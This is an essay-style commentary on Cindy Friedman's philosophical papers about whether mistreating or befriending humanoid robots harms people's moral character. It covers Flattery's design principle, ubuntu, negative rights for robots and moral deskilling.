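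The most serious objection is that nobody has shown the harm to be real. When Flattery wrote in 2023, he knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. Critics compare the case to violent video games, where decades of debate have not produced conclusive evidence that playing leads to real violence. Flattery replies that researchers could hardly run the decisive experiment, since they would have to give players the chance to assault someone. A 2020 resolution by the American Psychological Association reported an association between violent games and more aggression, less empathy and less moral engagement, though other research disagrees.

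This evidence is more useful to Friedman than to Flattery, because a loss of empathy or moral engagement plausibly counts by itself as moral harm in Friedman's sense. But an association doesn't show that the games caused the loss, and findings about on-screen characters may not apply to physical robots.

Flattery considers cruelty to animals a closer comparison, because animals, like robots, have bodies and respond in the same physical space. There is considerable evidence that people who abuse animals are more likely to abuse people. But Sweeney points out that this doesn't establish which causes which, and a lack of empathy might cause both. Flattery accepts this, and suggests that abusing animals could still entrench the underlying trait. That seems plausible to me, and it would be enough for Friedman's argument, since someone already callous can become more so. But it is still a conjecture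 when applied to robots, and the finding about animals that supports it is uncertain.

Treating robots *well* could also harm people. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) argues that self-respect requires us not to treat things without the relevant moral standing as our equals. On this view, people who give a chatbot the kind of respect they owe to a person debase themselves, even if unintentionally. As in Friedman's argument, people can be victims of their own behaviour towards a machine, but through too much respect rather than too little. The two worries are compatible, because one can refrain from tormenting a robot without treating it as an equal. But together they leave less room for harmless behaviour than either does alone, especially if a machine's design constantly encourages people to treat it as a person.

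### Building fewer lifelike robots

Flattery, who defends the indirect argument, concludes from it that if lifelike robots endanger people's characters, we could avoid much of the danger by not building them. It would be odd to create a new risk to people and then give rights to the robots that cause it, when we could have reduced the risk at the start. He therefore proposes that designers should, other things being equal, minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people will interact with.

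This principle requires more than honesty about what a robot is. A transparent panel that shows the circuits might stop people from believing that a robot is alive, but if Flattery is right about our reactions, they would still respond to its cries. However, the principle does not forbid everything that people can grow fond of, such as the robot vacuum cleaners that some owners treat as pets or the pet rocks that many people kept in the 1970s. Flattery is about machines that trigger our reactions whether we like it or not. Even then, other reasons may outweigh the principle, for example if a care robot could not do its job without seeming to have feelings, or if a robot could help some people become better.

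Friedman's argument supports the same advice to designers, but it is a weaker basis for a law, because an adult who damages his own character in private may be harming only himself, and liberal states usually allow that. The case for a law is stronger for children, since few people object to protecting them from harming themselves. Cappuccio and colleagues worry especially about children because bad tendencies encouraged while character is still forming are likely to become deeply ingrained.

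## How the paper has been cited and what Friedman wrote next

Researchers who cite Friedman's 2020 paper tend to use it to mark a position in the debate about robots' moral status. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks cites Friedman and Coeckelbergh for the distinction between direct moral consideration, which a robot would deserve because of its inherent value, and indirect consideration, which depends on its extrinsic value. The mention is brief, and the distinction is much broader than Friedman's argument, since a robot that is merely expensive also has extrinsic value.

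Banks also draws on Gray and Wegner's 2009 theory of moral typecasting, which is more relevant to Friedman than the citation is. According to this psychological theory, the more people see one party to a moral event as the agent, the more they see the other as the patient. Someone who watches a man beat a robot will therefore tend to see the man as the agent and the robot as the patient. Friedman claims that the man is both agent and patient, which goes against this tendency and may be why her claim sounds odd at first. But the theory is about how people perceive moral events, so it doesn't show that she is wrong about whom the beating harms.

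Flattery calls Darling the best-known advocate of giving some robots rights or protections out of respect for the moral status of humans. He lists Friedman among eighteen others who defend this position "at least to some extent".

I think the qualification is needed. In her abstract, Friedman discusses "how or whether to treat social robots morally" and doesn't mention rights. Flattery does use "rights" broadly, for any protection or assurance that a community gives a being through laws or unwritten but enforceable norms. One of his examples is the right to be called "Doctor" at formal university events. But a community has to establish even a right like this. In her abstract, Friedman gives at most a reason for individuals to behave well, and a reason to treat something well doesn't by itself give it rights.

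Friedman's own citations mostly follow the same pattern. In her 2022 paper on replacing human relations, she cites the 2020 paper just once, in a list of works on whether robots should be "treated morally well and even granted rights". By 2025, in *Artefacts of Change*, she had separated the two issues, citing the 2020 paper when discussing how people should treat robots and a different paper of hers when discussing whether robots should have rights.

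She also discussed the 2020 paper in a podcast interview with Sven Nyholm. Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a ten-year research programme of seven Dutch academic institutions, lists the interview under 1 November 2021 in *Cindy Friedman on "Social Robots"* (2021). Friedman had joined the programme as a doctoral student at Utrecht University, and Nyholm was one of her supervisors, according to the profile *Cindy Friedman* from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities. The interview is therefore not evidence of how outside critics received the paper.

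### From good treatment to rights

Friedman (2022) argued in *Granting Negative Rights to Humanoid Robots* that humanoid robots should at least have negative rights, which are rights to non-interference, such as freedom from violence or discrimination. Friedman reasoned that because people relate to humanoid robots in a human-like way, treating the robots immorally may damage people's own "moral fibre", or that of society as a whole. Rights that inhibit such treatment would therefore protect human society from moral degradation.

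*Granting negative rights to humanoid robots* is recognisably the 2020 argument with a policy added, and Flattery's description fits it well. Friedman is also more cautious about robots in this paper, and no longer says that they are only perceived moral patients. She defends the rights as a protection for humans, and "not necessarily only for the sake of robots", which leaves open whether a robot might also matter in itself.

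Negative rights suit her argument because it is about the effects of mistreatment. They don't require anyone to give the robot anything, such as repairs or electricity. A right against discrimination would cover Sparrow's case of the man who is polite to his white robot butler and beats his black one, though such a right may seem strange for a machine.

It is less clear why the robots need *rights*. Many countries forbid people to deface historic buildings without giving the buildings rights. A ban on beating humanoid robots in public could protect society's moral fibre in the same way. Friedman could reply that she means "rights" as loosely as Flattery does, but then the proposal amounts to a ban.

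Appealing to society's moral fibre rather than the individual's seems to avoid the usual liberal objection to laws that protect adults from themselves. But "society's moral fibre" could just mean the combined character of its members, in which case the law still protects people from themselves. If it means how people treat each other, the argument needs evidence that cruelty to robots leads people to be cruel to each other. The 2020 claim had the advantage of not needing such evidence.

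### Becoming fully human

The 2022 paper on replacing human relations develops the idea differently, using ubuntu, a tradition of ethical thought from sub-Saharan Africa. A Zulu saying associated with it, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, means roughly "I am because we are". In the version Friedman uses, everyone is biologically human, but people become *fully* human only by developing a good moral character, which they can do only through relationships with others.

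Her central argument has two premises:

1. We become more fully human through humane relations with other human beings.
2. We cannot have humane relations with humanoid robots.
3. So we cannot become more fully human through relations with humanoid robots.

Friedman holds that humane relations involve equality, reciprocity and solidarity, and she argues that current robots can offer none of these. People and robots are not equals, because robots are not biologically human and lack human capacities, and because people design them for their own use. Danaher has argued that robots could one day have powers similar to ours, which would make equality possible, but Friedman points out that he accepts that we are their masters for now. A robot can act as if it cares about someone but can't actually care, so the relationship isn't reciprocal. Solidarity requires emotional investment in other people,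 which someone might feel for a robot but the robot could not return.

On this argument, spending time with a robot raises a moral concern only when robots crowd out people, by which Friedman means that particular individuals see much less of other people because they regularly interact with a robot. She adopts the claim of Joanna Bryson, a critic of humanising robots, that we have limited time and attention for social relationships. Hours spent bonding with a robot therefore leave fewer for the relationships that improve our characters. In ubuntu, this loss matters morally because, on Augustine Shutte's account, our "deepest moral obligation" is to become more fully human.

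Friedman opens with Chuck, a Texan in the 2019 documentary *Hi AI!*, who is trying to start a romantic relationship with a humanoid robot called Harmony. They have coffee together, sit by a campfire and take a road trip. Chuck seems to treat Harmony well, so the 2020 argument gives no reason to worry about him. The ubuntu argument implies that he may be stunting his moral growth if Harmony replaces a human partner. Friedman's concern has moved from treating robots badly to treating them as human and letting them replace people.

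In both papers, people's behaviour towards a robot may be bad for their own moral character. The harm in the 2020 paper comes from what a person does to the robot, while in the 2022 paper it comes from what the person fails to do with other people. If the castaway beats his robot, he may be damaging his character, and the 2020 argument applies. If he befriends it instead, he isn't neglecting anyone, because there is nobody else on the island. He can't become more fully human, but that is because the shipwreck cut him off from other people.

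Ubuntu supplies an account of what good character is and why people ought to develop it, which the 2020 abstract lacks. It might also replace Kant's duties to oneself for philosophers who find those puzzling, though Friedman doesn't make this connection. She says that she will neither defend nor criticise ubuntu, so a reader who rejects ubuntu can also reject her conclusion.

Even readers who accept ubuntu might dispute the first premise. If humane relations are by definition relations with *human beings*, relations with robots cannot be humane however much the robots feel, and Friedman's discussion of reciprocity and solidarity is unnecessary. If humane relations depend on reciprocity and solidarity instead, a relationship with a future robot that could really care about someone might count. Friedman avoids the problem by limiting herself to current robots. According to *Social Robots and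 Society*, Chris Wareham draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same tradition: if people become persons through other persons, social robots could too, provided that people welcome them into the moral community.

The point about limited time also seems to count against long working hours and solitary hobbies, since they too leave less time for people. I think the best answer is that robots can satisfy the desire for company. A man who works late every night will probably get lonely and may eventually call a friend, but Chuck might never feel the need.

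Friedman considers the objection that robots could help people become fully human. The robot Kaspar, for example, is designed to make autistic children more open to social interaction with other people. Studies have also found that social robots in a community for older adults prompted conversations between residents and drew them into shared spaces. She replies that such robots only help people develop skills, and that people become more fully human through their relationships with other humans.

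This saves her conclusion but concedes a lot. If a robot leads a shy teenager to make three friends, ubuntu seems to give us a reason to welcome the robot. Whether robots are good or bad for moral growth then depends on whether they bring people together or keep them apart, which is an empirical question and may differ for each kind of user. Kaspar itself could do either, since its developers worry that some children will find it more comfortable than people and become less open to others. This effect on relationships is easier to study than the harm in the 2020 argument, because researchers don't have to ask anyone to abuse a robot. They can count how often people see their friends before and after they get one.

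Whether a robot harms its user may also depend on which human relationship it replaces. A woman who leaves a violent husband and lives with a companion robot has not lost a humane relationship, because she didn't have one. She may still miss the chance to form a better one, but the robot could equally give her the confidence to look for it. Friedman mentions Neil McArthur's similar suggestion that sex robots might help people overcome sexual trauma through safe, controlled experiences.

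### Lost skills and changed norms

Nyholm, Friedman and their co-authors repeat the ubuntu argument in their 2023 chapter, *Social Robots and Society*. They summarise it with the words "Or so Friedman argues", so the chapter as a whole doesn't endorse it. They also survey the reasons philosophers give for seeing robots as moral patients, including the properties robots might have, imitate or symbolise and the ways people relate to them.

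Friedman's 2020 claim does not fit into this survey because these views are all about the robot, whereas she had argued that the actual moral patient is the human. Sparrow's view comes closest, because he thinks cruelty to a robot can reflect badly on the person. The chapter keeps her worry about replacing people but not her earlier claim that the human is the victim.

Utrecht University published Friedman's doctoral thesis, *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots*, on 21 March 2025 (Friedman 2025). It brings together papers on what happens when people relate to humanoid robots as if they were human, including how this affects the people themselves. She had raised that question in her 2020 paper, but in the thesis, as in her 2022 papers, she asks it only about humanoids. In 2020 she called the moral relation between humans and social robots in general "unique", whereas in the thesis abstract she describes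 the ethical implications as unique to humanoid robots.

Friedman published *Artefacts of Change* a week later. In it she argues that the debate about how to classify robots, for example as tools, persons or moral patients, leaves out how robots may change the way people relate to technology, to each other and to themselves. The last of these is the furthest from her earlier work. If a machine can look and act like a human being, people may search for something else that makes them special, or come to think of themselves as machines.

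Friedman still counts crowding out among her worries about how people relate to each other, and she adds what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling". People acquire moral skills through practice and can lose them without it. Friedman's example is patience, which we learn by putting up with other people's faults. Someone whose robot meets their every need would have fewer chances to learn patience, and might become less tolerant of people who are not so accommodating.

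Deskilling is a broader worry than crowding out, because it could affect someone like Chuck even if he still saw his friends at weekends. But it depends more on how the robot is designed. A manufacturer could build a robot that sulks, forgets things and sometimes refuses a request, though customers may not want to buy one. Living with it might take a lot of patience. Friedman raises the loss of patience as a question and doesn't claim that it has happened.

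Friedman still distinguishes real from perceived moral patients, and she now supports her claim that current robots are not real ones by arguing that they feel nothing, however people treat them. She also still discusses the mistreatment of robots, but for the idea that it may damage our characters or make us treat other people worse, she cites Sparrow, Anne Gerdes and Darling rather than her own 2020 paper. She discusses the mistreatment under the heading of how people behave towards each other, so the people at risk are mainly those the abuser may go on to treat badly. She does not repeat her claim that the abuser is the actual moral patient.
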